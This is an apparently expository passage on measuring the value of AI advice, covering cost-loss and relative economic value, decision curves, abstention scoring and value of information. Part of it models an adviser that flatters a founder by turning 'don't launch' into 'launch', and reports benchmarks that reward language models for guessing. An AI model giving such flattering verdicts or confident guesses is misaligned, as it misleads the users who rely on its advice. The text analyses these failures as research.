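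When AI advice is compared with human advice, the result depends on who the human adviser is. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The human advisers were strangers who wrote about 65 words each, compared with the AI's 525, and only 64 percent of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human. People rated the AI's advice much higher than the human's. Average donations were £25.80 with the AI, £28.30 with a human and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. An evaluator who compared only the ratings would have favoured the AI, even though neither adviser had clearly changed the average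 donation.

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compares AI answers with a more demanding baseline, the top-voted replies on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. People with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counselors, preferred the AI answers. They also rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy. A developer deciding whether to release an update needs this kind of comparison with the previous model, but here it relied on raters' opinions, and nobody followed the advice.

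Some comparison conditions isolate one part of the advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, assigned 2,302 people to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships and the rest about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5 percent of those who had talked about hobbies. Without the hobby group, readers would greatly overestimate how much the personal advice added. This design separates the effect of discussing a problem from the effect of chatting with an AI, but cannot show whether people would have been better off without AI.

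*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to name and justify their control condition, which might be no tool, a dummy interface, another tool or standard practice. If the question is whether people should use an assistant, the main comparison should be with what they would otherwise do. For the grower, that probably means using the free public forecast. A second comparison, with the base rate, is still useful because it shows the total value of forecasts.

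Keeping AI out of the comparison condition is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, notes that search engines now include AI answers and that participants can use a chatbot outside study hours. If people normally use these tools when they search, an evaluator interested in everyday benefit should allow and record their use. Measuring what AI adds compared with having no AI at all would require blocking them.

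### When only the user can say what is good

The grower's payoffs are in dollars, and nearly any grower would accept them. When someone is deciding whether to leave a job or forgive a sister, an outsider who sets the payoffs may just be imposing their own values. Financial advice raises this problem too. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research that judged AI advice by whether it would move people closer to the levels of saving and spending that are optimal in standard economic models. But a woman who saves less than that because she supports her parents has not necessarily made a mistake.

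An evaluator doesn't need to know users' preferences when one option is better for everyone. Researchers have tested such choices using index funds that hold the same shares but charge different fees, so the fund with the lowest fee is best for every investor. These tests can expose clearly bad advice, but they reveal little about how an assistant handles trade-offs, which most personal decisions involve.

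Another approach is to ask people what they want before they see any advice, so that an assistant can't score well by talking users into wanting whatever they chose. But general questions about values are a poor basis for payoffs. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a values questionnaire and used the answers to identify the option that best fit each person's values in eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Participants then chose which of three AI advisers they would want to ask.

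In 40 percent of cases, participants picked the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite option, making it the most common choice. They picked the adviser that matched both their values and their favored option in 31 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative grounded in what they care about. The questionnaire may also have misidentified which option some participants preferred, since someone who values friendship could reasonably stay home to avoid overextending herself. Park and colleagues did not ask participants what they would do. Either way, an evaluator should ask people about the actual options and results they face.

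The evaluator can also wait and ask the person how the decision turned out. By then she knows things that no questionnaire could have anticipated, but she has lived through only one option and may defend it because she chose it. Random assignment solves part of this problem, because the evaluator can compare average results with and without the advice instead of asking people to imagine the option they didn't choose. Choosing when to ask is harder. Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting difference in well-being between people who had discussed personal problems with the AI and people who had discussed hobbies, but two or three weeks is too short to judge most career decisions. Developers who want to train assistants on later ratings face the same delay.

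### Specifying a job offer

Suppose a man with a secure job has an offer from a young company. He would enjoy the new work more, but the company might fail.

| Item | The job decision |
|---|---|
| Actions | Accept, decline, or accept only with guaranteed severance pay |
| Uncertain states | The new job lasts at least two years, or the company lays him off sooner |
| Payoffs, on his own scale | New job lasts: 100. Stays in his present job: 60. Laid off with severance: 30. Laid off without it: 0 |
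| What he already knows | Both salaries, the hours, and what the company told him about its finances |
| Comparison condition | A web search and a talk with his wife |

The scores come from questions the evaluator asks him before he sees any advice. He names the best result, which scores 100, and the worst, which scores 0. The evaluator then asks what chance of the new job lasting would make accepting it exactly as attractive to him as staying put. He answers 60 percent, so staying scores 60. Decision analysts call this question a standard gamble. It measures how much he wants each result, without requiring anyone else to approve.

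Suppose the chance that the job lasts is really 50 percent. Accepting has an expected score of 50, so he should stay where he is. But if the company agrees to severance pay, the expected score for accepting rises to 65 (half of 100 plus half of 30). An assistant that suggests asking for it could raise his expected score from 60 to 65 without telling him anything new about the company's prospects. An evaluator who listed only "accept" and "decline" would miss this benefit.

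In a laboratory experiment, the evaluator can state that the chance is 50 percent. For a real offer, nobody knows the chance, so the evaluator has to follow many people with similar choices, some with the assistant and some without, and ask them two years later where they ended up on the scale they set at the start. By then, some will want different things, perhaps because they have had a child or come to hate the commute. The evaluator should also ask for a second score based on what they want now and report both, because an assistant may appear helpful on one score and useless on the other.

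## The cost-loss method for yes-or-no decisions

The cost-loss method measures the value of advice to someone deciding whether to pay for a precaution against an event that may not happen. Meteorologists developed it, and Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Anders Ångström in 1922. An evaluator needs a record of advice and outcomes, plus the user's cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

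For the grower described earlier, running the heaters costs C = $2,000 and prevents a frost loss of L = $10,000. If the chance of frost is p, leaving the heaters off costs pL on average, and running them costs C whatever the weather. The grower should run them when pL is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L, which here is 20 percent.

The used-car decision has the same form, with walking away as the precaution. Walking away costs the buyer the $1,000 gain from a sound car and prevents a $3,000 loss, the difference between gaining $1,000 and losing $2,000. The ratio of cost to loss is one-third, the same cutoff as before.

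### From expenses to relative economic value

Suppose frost occurs on 10 percent of nights (the base rate, s). A frost service warns the grower before 80 percent of frosty nights (its hit rate, H) and on 10 percent of frost-free nights (its false-alarm rate, F). Over 100 nights, the grower receives 8 correct warnings and 9 false ones, and 2 frosts occur without warning. As with the flight delays described earlier, most of the warnings are false because the event is rare.

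The evaluator compares the grower's average expense per night with three kinds of information:

- **Base rate only.** Running the heaters every night costs $2,000. Never running them costs $1,000, because the grower loses $10,000 one night in ten. The cheaper policy is never to run them, so the expense is $1,000.
- **The warnings.** The grower runs the heaters on 17 nights and loses the crop on 2. That comes to $54,000, or $540 per night.
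- **Perfect foresight.** The grower runs the heaters on the 10 frosty nights only, which averages $200.

The warnings save $460 per night, and perfect foresight would save $800. Relative economic value, V, is the first saving as a share of the second, which is about 0.58. In general:

E(base rate) = min(C, sL)

E(advice) = [Hs + F(1 − s)]C + (1 − H)sL

E(perfect) = sC

V = [E(base rate) − E(advice)] / [E(base rate) − E(perfect)]

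Dividing every expense by L, and writing a for C/L, gives a formula with no dollars in it:

V = [min(a, s) − F(1 − s)a + Hs(1 − a) − s] / [min(a, s) − sa]

A value of 1 means the advice is as good as perfect foresight, and 0 means it is no better than the base rate. The usual citation for this measure is Richardson's *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) issued it as a memorandum in 1998, and it appeared as a journal paper in 2000.

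V can also be negative. Suppose two neighbors face the same frost risk, each with $10,000 at stake. One protects the blossom with cheap sprinklers, and the other has to hire a helicopter to push warm air down onto the trees.

| Precaution | Cost per night | C/L | Expense with base rate only | Expense following the warnings | Expense with perfect foresight | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinklers | $200 | 0.02 | $200 (run every night) | $234 | $20 | −0.19 |
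| Heaters | $2,000 | 0.2 | $1,000 (never run) | $540 | $200 | 0.58 |
| Helicopter | $6,000 | 0.6 | $1,000 (never hire) | $1,220 | $600 | −0.55 |

The same warnings help the grower with heaters but harm both neighbors if they follow them. The chance of frost is 8 in 17, or 47 percent, after a warning and 2 in 83, or about 2.4 percent, without one. The grower with sprinklers should therefore run them even on nights without a warning, and the grower who needs a helicopter shouldn't hire it even after one. Both would do best to ignore the service, so its potential value to them is zero, and the negative figures reflect the losses they would incur by following its warnings.

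Real users often have low ratios. Richardson lists published estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for choosing an aircraft's fuel load, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A real orchard may therefore be more like the one with sprinklers than the one with heaters.

### Where the value peaks

V is highest for a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. Rearranging the formula separately for users below and above that point makes the reason clearer.

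If a is below s: V = (1 − F) − (1 − H) × s(1 − a) / [a(1 − s)]

If a is above s: V = H − F × a(1 − s) / [s(1 − a)]

Without advice, a user whose ratio a is below s would always take the precaution, so the risk in following the advice is a missed event. The penalty for misses shrinks as a rises toward s. A user whose ratio is above s would never take the precaution without advice, so the risk is a false alarm, and the penalty for false alarms grows as a rises. At a = s, both formulas give V = H − F, which is 0.7 for the frost service.

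Richardson explains in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* that when a = s, always protecting and never protecting cost the same, so the base rate doesn't help in choosing between them and the forecast can add the most value. Meteorologists also use H − F, called the Peirce score or Kuipers score, to measure skill. A forecaster who reports only this score is reporting the forecast's value to the user it can help most.

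### Why probabilities serve more users than a verdict

A frost warning service must decide how likely frost has to be before it issues a warning, and that threshold suits only some users. Suppose the service has been warning growers whenever its estimate was above 20 percent, and it now publishes the estimates instead.

| Stated chance of frost | Nights out of 100 | Frosts on those nights |
|---|---|---|
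| 80% | 5 | 4 |
| 33% | 12 | 4 |
| 10% | 20 | 2 |
| 0% | 63 | 0 |

These probabilities use information the service had all along, and they are calibrated, meaning that frost comes as often as forecast. The grower with heaters acts on the same 17 nights as before and gains nothing from the change, but the other two growers benefit. The grower with sprinklers runs them on 37 nights and never loses the crop, which costs $74 per night and gives a V of 0.70. The grower who needs a helicopter hires it on only 5 nights and accepts the risk on the rest, which costs $900 per night and gives a V of 0.25.

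V is a share, so a user with a higher V does not necessarily save more money. The sprinklers have a V of 0.70 and save $126 per night, while the heaters have a V of 0.58 and save $460.

Murphy showed in 1977 that calibrated probabilities are more valuable than either the base rate or a yes-or-no forecast across all cost-loss ratios, though a yes-or-no forecast can be equally valuable when it uses the user's threshold, as it does for the heaters. Badly calibrated probabilities can be less valuable than a yes-or-no forecast for some users. In the forecasts Murphy examined, however, probabilities mostly kept their advantage when they were moderately miscalibrated.

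Users also have to apply the right threshold. In one set of ECMWF temperature forecasts, Richardson found that someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 would get 40 percent of the value of perfect foresight by acting whenever the stated chance was 10 percent or more. The same person would get no value by acting only when the chance was above 50 percent.

NOAA compared a single detailed run of a weather model with an ensemble of 14 coarser runs that took a similar amount of computing. The share of ensemble runs that predicted an event served as its probability. For forecasts one day ahead, the single run was better only for users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5. For forecasts three or more days ahead, the ensemble was better for every user.

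An assistant that tells someone "don't buy this car" has also chosen a threshold for them. If it instead gives a calibrated probability of a fault, the mechanic and the ordinary buyer can each apply their own threshold.

### Value curves and averages

A value curve plots V against the cost-loss ratio, so readers can find their own ratio and see what the advice is worth to them. The curve for the frost warnings rises above zero at a ratio of 0.024, peaks at V = 0.7 when the ratio is 0.1, and falls below zero at a ratio of 0.47.

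Palmer and Richardson (2014) drew such curves in *Decisions, decisions…!* for forecasts of more than 5 millimeters of rain in a day over Europe. ECMWF's ensemble was more valuable than its single high-resolution forecast at every ratio, and the single forecast had no value for users with very low or very high ratios. AI weather models show a similar pattern. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a model that gives a single forecast had value one day ahead for ratios from about 0.06 to 0.56, while an ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.89. The ensemble's advantage was less clear for strong winds, because its peak value was higher (0.34 against 0.23) but it had value only up to a ratio of 0.25, slightly below the single forecast's limit of 0.28.

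Developers often want one number instead of a curve, which requires an assumption about the users. Suppose users all have the same amount to lose and their cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their combined saving, as a share of what perfect foresight would save them, then equals the Brier skill score. Palmer and Richardson credit this result to a 1966 paper by Murphy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The skill score is the percentage by which a forecast lowers the Brier score compared with always stating the base rate.

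For the frost service, this average is 0.41 when it publishes probabilities and −0.22 when it issues warnings and everyone follows them. Half of these imaginary users have ratios above 0.5, but few real users seem to have ratios that high. If the ratios are spread evenly between 0.02 and 0.2, the average for the same warnings is 0.61. In *A skill score based on economic value for probability forecasts*, Wilks (2001) proposed reporting the whole curve and warned that a single score can depend very strongly on the assumed mix of users.

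The choice matters most for rare events. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of heavy rain, which fell about 2 percent of the time. The Brier skill score was only 0.06, although the best-placed users got about 60 percent of the value of perfect foresight.

Palmer and Richardson extend the average to cover every rainfall threshold as well as every user. They write that if perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, doubling this broader score from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the saving from €10 billion to €20 billion. The arithmetic is right for their idealized users, but nobody knows how closely real European users resemble them.

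Another shortcut estimates value from a forecast's average error. An online tool from NCAR, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, does this for electric utilities, event planners and rocket launches. The method assumes that a model provides the same share of the possible savings to every user, and calculates that share from how much smaller the model's typical error is than a reference model's. This can mislead, since the same forecasts in the frost example had a V of 0.58 for one grower and −0.55 for another. NCAR tells users not to plan budgets with the figures.

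### AI weather models

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the Google DeepMind AI model of the same name, which produces an ensemble of 15-day forecasts. On the weather of 2019, the model was more accurate than ENS, ECMWF's ensemble, on 97.4 percent of 1,320 measures, and its largest improvements were mostly between 10 and 30 percent.

GenCast's advantage over ENS in relative economic value was larger in the highlighted cases. For a heatwave with temperatures above the 99.99th percentile, where positioning relief supplies costs a twentieth of the harm it prevents, GenCast's value one day ahead was 1.9 times that of ENS. For tropical cyclones and a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, its value was 11 percent higher than ENS's one day ahead, 38 percent higher at three days and 106 percent higher at five.

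These percentages are relative changes in V. A rise of 106 percent could take V from 0.3 to 0.62 or from 0.03 to 0.06, and the second would save users far less. The results are also potential values calculated from past weather, and nobody acted on the forecasts.

The result also depends on how the evaluator chooses the threshold for acting. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which evaluates forecasts of extreme rain over the next six hours, tries every available threshold for each cost-loss ratio and reports the highest V, which is the value to a user who has learned from experience how to correct the model's probabilities. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) uses the cost-loss ratio as the threshold, which gives the value to a user who acts on the probabilities as stated. An evaluator of AI assistants should usually use the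 cost-loss ratio too, because a person who hears "25 percent" from an assistant has no record with which to correct it.

The models in *Probabilistic Transformers* provided little or no value for rain and wind at cost-loss ratios below 0.01. Ensemble size may be part of the reason, since an ensemble of 50 runs cannot produce a probability between 0 and 2 percent. Richardson found that for an event that happens 1 percent of the time, users with low ratios could still benefit from increasing an ensemble to several hundred runs.

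### Decision curve analysis in medicine

Doctors use a very similar method to decide whether a prediction model is worth using. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) aimed to account for the consequences for patients with only the data that researchers already use to test a model. Their method starts from a threshold probability, the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would choose treatment.

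*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives this threshold from the harm of treating someone who is well and the benefit of treating someone who is ill. The threshold is the harm divided by the sum of the two, which is the same as the cost-loss ratio. In the frost example, heating on a mild night wastes $2,000 and heating on a frosty night saves a net $8,000, so the threshold is 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2.

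*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula for a model's net benefit:

Net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Sensitivity is the hit rate, 1 − specificity is the false-alarm rate, prevalence is the base rate, and w is the odds at the threshold, a/(1 − a). For the grower with heaters, w is 0.25 and the net benefit is 0.08 − 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0575. The warnings are as good as 5.75 correct warnings per 100 nights with no false alarms. Dividing the net benefit by the base rate gives 0.575, the same V as before. This conversion works whenever the threshold is at or above the base rate. When the threshold is below the base rate, treating everyone is the better default, and the evaluator has to account for its net benefit.

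Plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds means doctors don't have to agree on exactly how bad an unnecessary treatment is. It also helps when one model is more accurate but another is better calibrated. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One was better at ranking men by risk (0.67 against 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't choose between the models from these facts, but a decision curve compares the consequences of using each one at the threshold the doctor would apply.

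Researchers still have to justify the range of thresholds. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* used 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent for bleeding after a tonsillectomy, because these are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8 to 3.5 percent but below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable. Since every threshold is above the usual rate, the model has to beat the default of giving nobody extra care.

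### Scoring a language model for answering or abstaining

A language model that is unsure of a fact can give its best guess or answer "I don't know." Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so guessing is always the better strategy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

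The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, with each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns this on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the model should answer only if its confidence is above 75 percent.

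This is a cost-loss problem in which the harmful event is a wrong answer and the precaution is to abstain. A correct answer scores 1 point more than abstaining and 4 points more than a wrong answer, so the cost-loss ratio is 0.25. The model should abstain when its chance of being wrong is above 25 percent.

The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns show those results under different penalties.

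| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score per 100 questions, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher only if a wrong answer does less than about 1/25 as much harm as a right answer does good. With a penalty of 1, both models score below zero, so a user who believed every answer would be better off with no answers. However, the models were not told about the penalty and might have abstained more often if they had been.

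Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on four models released in 2025, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. When they scored the models with a penalty of 1 but did not mention the penalty in the prompt, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question and Grok 4 averaged 0.02. When they explained the scoring in the prompt, the averages rose to 0.18 and 0.22. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 improved less.

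The models still guessed too often when mistakes were heavily penalized. Kalai and colleagues found that all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt explained the rule, so a model that always abstained would have scored higher.

They also tried a simple safeguard of having the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. But it raised the model's score with a penalty of 1 from 0.43 to 0.52.

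Abstention scoring uses the form of the cost-loss method but not its payoffs. The 2025 paper allows arbitrary or even random thresholds, because the real harm of an error depends on the question and the user. Kalai and colleagues add that real users seldom state a threshold. An evaluator who has already specified a decision can do better by basing the penalty on that user's payoffs. The score also has no category for an answer such as "probably, but check," which might be the most useful one.

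### Limits of the method

The basic method assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. When it prevents only part, Richardson shows that the same formula works if the evaluator divides the cost of acting by the preventable part of the loss. If the heaters save only half the crop, the ratio is $2,000 ÷ $5,000, so the grower should run them only when the chance of frost reaches 40 percent. V falls from 0.58 to 0.2 and the saving from $460 per night to $60, even though the warnings are just as accurate.

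It also assumes that the user cares only about average expense over many decisions. A grower who would go bankrupt after one lost crop should start running the heaters at a chance of frost below 20 percent. To allow for this, the evaluator can replace dollars with scores from standard-gamble questions like those about the job offer. If the grower gives a score of 1 to no expense, 0 to a lost crop and 0.95 to a night's heating, the threshold falls to 1 − 0.95, or 5 percent. Richardson thinks most users are probably averse to risk in this way.

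The formula's baseline is a user who knows the base rate and acts on it correctly. If growers already follow the free public forecast, the evaluator should replace E(base rate) with their expense when using that forecast. Someone asking an assistant about an unfamiliar gearbox may not know the base rate, so the standard formula can understate what the advice adds for them.

The formula covers only two actions, so choices with more options require the value-of-information method. V also assumes that users act on the advice exactly as the rule says, so only an experiment can show how much of that value they would gain in practice.

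Rare events make every figure less certain. A hit rate of 80 percent based on 10 frosts is compatible with a true rate from about 49 to 94 percent. For the grower with heaters, that uncertainty alone means V could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.72.

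## The value-of-information method for wider choices

The cost-loss method suits a person choosing whether to take a precaution. A founder deciding how widely to launch a product, or a worker deciding how to divide her savings, has more than two options. The value-of-information method handles any number of actions and outcomes. The value of the advice is the expected payoff of choosing after it arrives minus the expected payoff of choosing before it arrives.

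Let y be a signal, such as an adviser's answer, and let S(a, θ) again be the payoff of action a in state θ. E stands for an average weighted by probability. Then:

Value of information = E[maxₐ E(S(a, θ) | y)] − maxₐ E[S(a, θ)]

The last term is the payoff of the best single action, chosen without the signal. In the term before it, the person hears the signal, revises her beliefs and picks the best action for them. The outer average is over all the signals she might hear.

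If the signal always revealed the true state, she could pick the best action every time:

Value of perfect information = E[maxₐ S(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[S(a, θ)]

The value of perfect information is the upper bound on what any adviser can be worth. For the grower with heaters, the adviser was worth $460 per night and perfect information $800, and the ratio of the first to the second was the relative economic value.

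The theory comes from statistics. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) studied when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision. He showed that this holds whenever someone could imitate the weaker source by adding random noise to the stronger one's answers. He also proved the converse for problems with two states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended the theory to sources with infinitely many possible answers.

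Many pairs of advisers cannot be ranked this way. For a buyer who would lose $2,000 on a faulty car, the car assistant described earlier that flagged 25 cars was worth $200 and the one that flagged 45 was worth $150. If the buyer would lose $10,000 instead, the first is still worth $200 but the second is worth $550, so the order reverses.

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 2000; first published 1961) turned the theory into practical calculations, such as whether a survey is worth its price. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) applied the same reasoning to business decisions. Howard argued that how much an uncertainty matters depends on the consequences as well as the probabilities.

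### Why free advice cannot hurt an ideal user

An ideal user cannot expect to be worse off for hearing free advice. Whatever the answer, she can still take the action that looked best beforehand, and she switches only if another action looks better given her revised beliefs. If no answer would change her choice, the advice has no value to her. That may have been true for many people in the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, where advice had no clear effect on how much people gave or how confident they were in their decision.

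This guarantee assumes that she knows how reliable the advice is and that the advice does not change what else she finds out before choosing. Either assumption can fail for real users, and the advice can then leave them worse off.

### A product launch

A founder is deciding whether to launch a product. Launching earns $100,000 if customers want the product and loses $80,000 if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Not launching earns nothing. Without advice, she should launch, because the expected payoff is $10,000.

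Suppose she can ask an adviser who gives the right verdict 80 percent of the time, whether the product is good or bad.

| Adviser's answer | How often | Chance of success after hearing it | Expected payoff of launching | Best choice | Payoff of best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Launch" | 50% | 80% | 64 | Launch | 64 |
| "Don't" | 50% | 20% | −44 | Don't launch | 0 |

Her expected payoff with the adviser is 32, the average of 64 and 0, so the advice is worth 22. Perfect information would let her launch only good products, raising her expected payoff to 50, so it would be worth 40.

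An adviser can also be right more often than a coin toss and have no value. If the adviser were right 55 percent of the time, a product the adviser recommended against would have a 45 percent chance of success, and launching it would still pay 1 on average, so she would launch whatever the adviser said. In this example, advice has value only if it is right more than about 55.6 percent of the time.

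The formula works the same way when the founder has more options. Suppose she could also launch in one region, which would earn 60 or lose 10. Without advice, that is now her best choice, with an expected payoff of 25. With advice, she should launch everywhere after a "launch" (expected payoff 64) and in one region after a "don't" (expected payoff 4), which averages 34. The adviser's accuracy hasn't changed, but the value of the advice has fallen from 22 to 9 because she has a better fallback. An evaluator who left out the regional launch would report 22, more than twice the true value.

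### An adviser that agrees too often

Suppose that, in the earlier choice between launching and not launching, the founder makes it clear that she wants to launch. The adviser reaches the same verdicts as before, but to please her it changes a "don't launch" to "launch" with probability q. She knows it does this.

When she does hear "don't," it is as reliable as ever, and heeding it saves her an expected loss of 44. But she now hears it only ½(1 − q) of the time, so the value of the advice is:

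½(1 − q) × 44 = 22(1 − q)

Suppose users approve of 90 percent of answers that agree with them and 60 percent of answers that don't. The adviser agrees with the founder ½(1 + q) of the time, so its approval rate is 75 + 15q percent.

| Chance of changing a "don't," q | Correct verdicts | Founder's expected payoff | Value of the advice | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 32 | 22 | 75% |
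| 0.5 | 65% | 21 | 11 | 82.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 0 | 90% |

If a developer tested both extremes on 1,000 users like her, the honest adviser would get about 750 thumbs-ups and the worthless one about 900. The approval rates are invented, but the worthless adviser would still get more thumbs-ups whenever users approve of agreement more often than disagreement.

Anyone could imitate the agreeing adviser by taking the honest adviser's answers and changing some of them at random. By Blackwell's result, the agreeing adviser therefore cannot be worth more than the honest one to an ideal user, whatever the decision or payoffs.

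### Mistaking agreement for evidence

Pure agreement (q = 1) has no value to a founder who knows the AI always agrees, but it doesn't harm her. She launches, as she would have without it, and expects to make 10. Even if she took the answer seriously, she would still launch and her payoff would be the same.

Extra confidence does harm when it leads to a different action. Suppose she could also launch on twice the scale, which would earn 200 if the product succeeds but lose 200 if it fails, because she would have to borrow. At even odds, the larger launch has an expected payoff of 0, so she should stay with the smaller one. But if she treats the adviser's "launch" as independent evidence that is right 80 percent of the time, she will value the larger launch at 120 and the smaller one at 64, and choose the larger. The product's real chance of success is still 50 percent, so her expected payoff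 falls from 10 to 0. The realized value of the advice is −10, although its potential value is zero.

This can happen even if she is not very credulous, because the larger launch looks better to anyone who puts the chance of success above about 54.5 percent.

If the adviser is honest, the option of doubling the stake benefits her. She would double the stake after a "launch" and stay out after a "don't," for an expected payoff of 60, which makes the honest advice worth 50. Having more ways to act on good advice also increases how much a person can lose by mistaking flattery for it.

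Asking again makes the founder's estimate worse. If she puts the question to the agreeing adviser in three separate chats and counts each "launch" as new evidence, her estimated chance of success rises from 50 percent to 80, then 94, then 98. She makes the same mistake as the user in Batista and Griffiths' model, who treats examples chosen to fit the user's own guess as independent evidence.

### When advice replaces the user's own search

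People often look for more information after hearing advice. A doctor may order tests, and a car buyer may pay for an inspection. If advice makes this search seem less worthwhile, the final decision can be worse even when the advice is accurate and the user understands it.

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. The patient has a 10 percent chance of a severe illness, for which treatment has a payoff of 3, and a 30 percent chance of a mild one, for which the payoff is 1. In the remaining 60 percent of cases, treatment does harm and has a payoff of −3. Withholding treatment always has a payoff of 0. The doctor can run tests first, which cost more the more uncertainty they remove.

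An AI system then offers free advice that identifies every severe case without error.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff of the treatment decision | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Average cost of testing | 0.244 | 0 |
| Payoff minus cost | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Without the AI, testing is worthwhile because it can reveal either illness. Once the AI has ruled out the severe illness, the benefit of finding mild cases is too small to justify the cost of testing. The doctor stops testing and treats only severe cases, so patients with the mild illness go untreated, including those whom testing would have found. The average payoff falls by 17.6 percent.

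The doctor is still better off overall because the savings on tests outweigh the loss. Whether the advice helped therefore depends on whose payoff the evaluator is measuring. If a shopper spends an hour less comparing vacuum cleaners and buys a slightly worse one, the evaluator should count the saved hour in her payoff. But if the doctor saves effort and the patient bears the consequences, the evaluator should report the quality of the treatment decision separately. Chen and colleagues focus on the final decision partly because outsiders often cannot observe how much effort went into it.

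The launch example cannot produce this effect because it has only two states, success and failure. Chen and colleagues prove that with two states, free advice never lowers the expected payoff of the final decision, whatever the actions and payoffs, for a broad class of search costs. Two states leave only one question to investigate, so advice can change how much the user searches but cannot draw her attention from one question to another, as it can with three states.

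AI advice can also shift a user's search toward the wrong question. In another of their examples, users earn 30 points for correctly classifying any of three urgent conditions and 5 for a routine one. The AI's advice often makes the routine condition look more likely, so the user spends less effort telling the urgent ones apart. The average payoff falls from 4.594 to 4.567, a loss of only 0.6 percent.

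Better advice does not always fix the problem. Chen and colleagues show that whenever a signal causes this kind of harm, there is a series of increasingly informative signals along which decisions first get worse and then improve. Somewhat informative advice may discourage a search without being good enough to replace it. Making advice easier to understand can have the same effect.

These are mathematical examples with invented payoffs, so they show that the harm is possible but not how common it is. An evaluator can still record how many tests people order, how many documents they read and how many colleagues they ask. If people with an assistant do less of this, the evaluator should check whether the information they didn't gather would have changed any decisions.

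### What advice adds to what the user already knows

The launch adviser was worth 22 to a founder who knew only that success and failure were equally likely. Most people who ask for advice know more than that. Suppose the founder's own judgment is right 70 percent of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's. Her expected payoff from acting on her judgment alone would be 23. With the adviser's help too, it would be 32, so the adviser adds 9.

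In this case, she would also get 32 by relying on the adviser alone. She should follow the adviser whenever they disagree, so her own judgment adds nothing.

An adviser who had read the same market report as the founder and always reached the same conclusion would add nothing either, though it could help someone who had not read the report. The adviser could also mislead the founder. If she counted their agreeing verdicts as independent, she would put her chance of being right at 84 percent when it was still 70, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an AI's information alone from its value in combination with what the person knows. Higher scores on a fixed benchmark are evidence about the value alone, but the combined value is usually what matters when a person makes the final decision.

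Evaluators can seldom list everything a person knows. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, get around this by using her decisions as a record of it. If she used a piece of information, it should show up as a pattern in what she decided. They define the added value of a signal V, given the person's own decisions D, as:

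Added value = R(D and V) − R(D)

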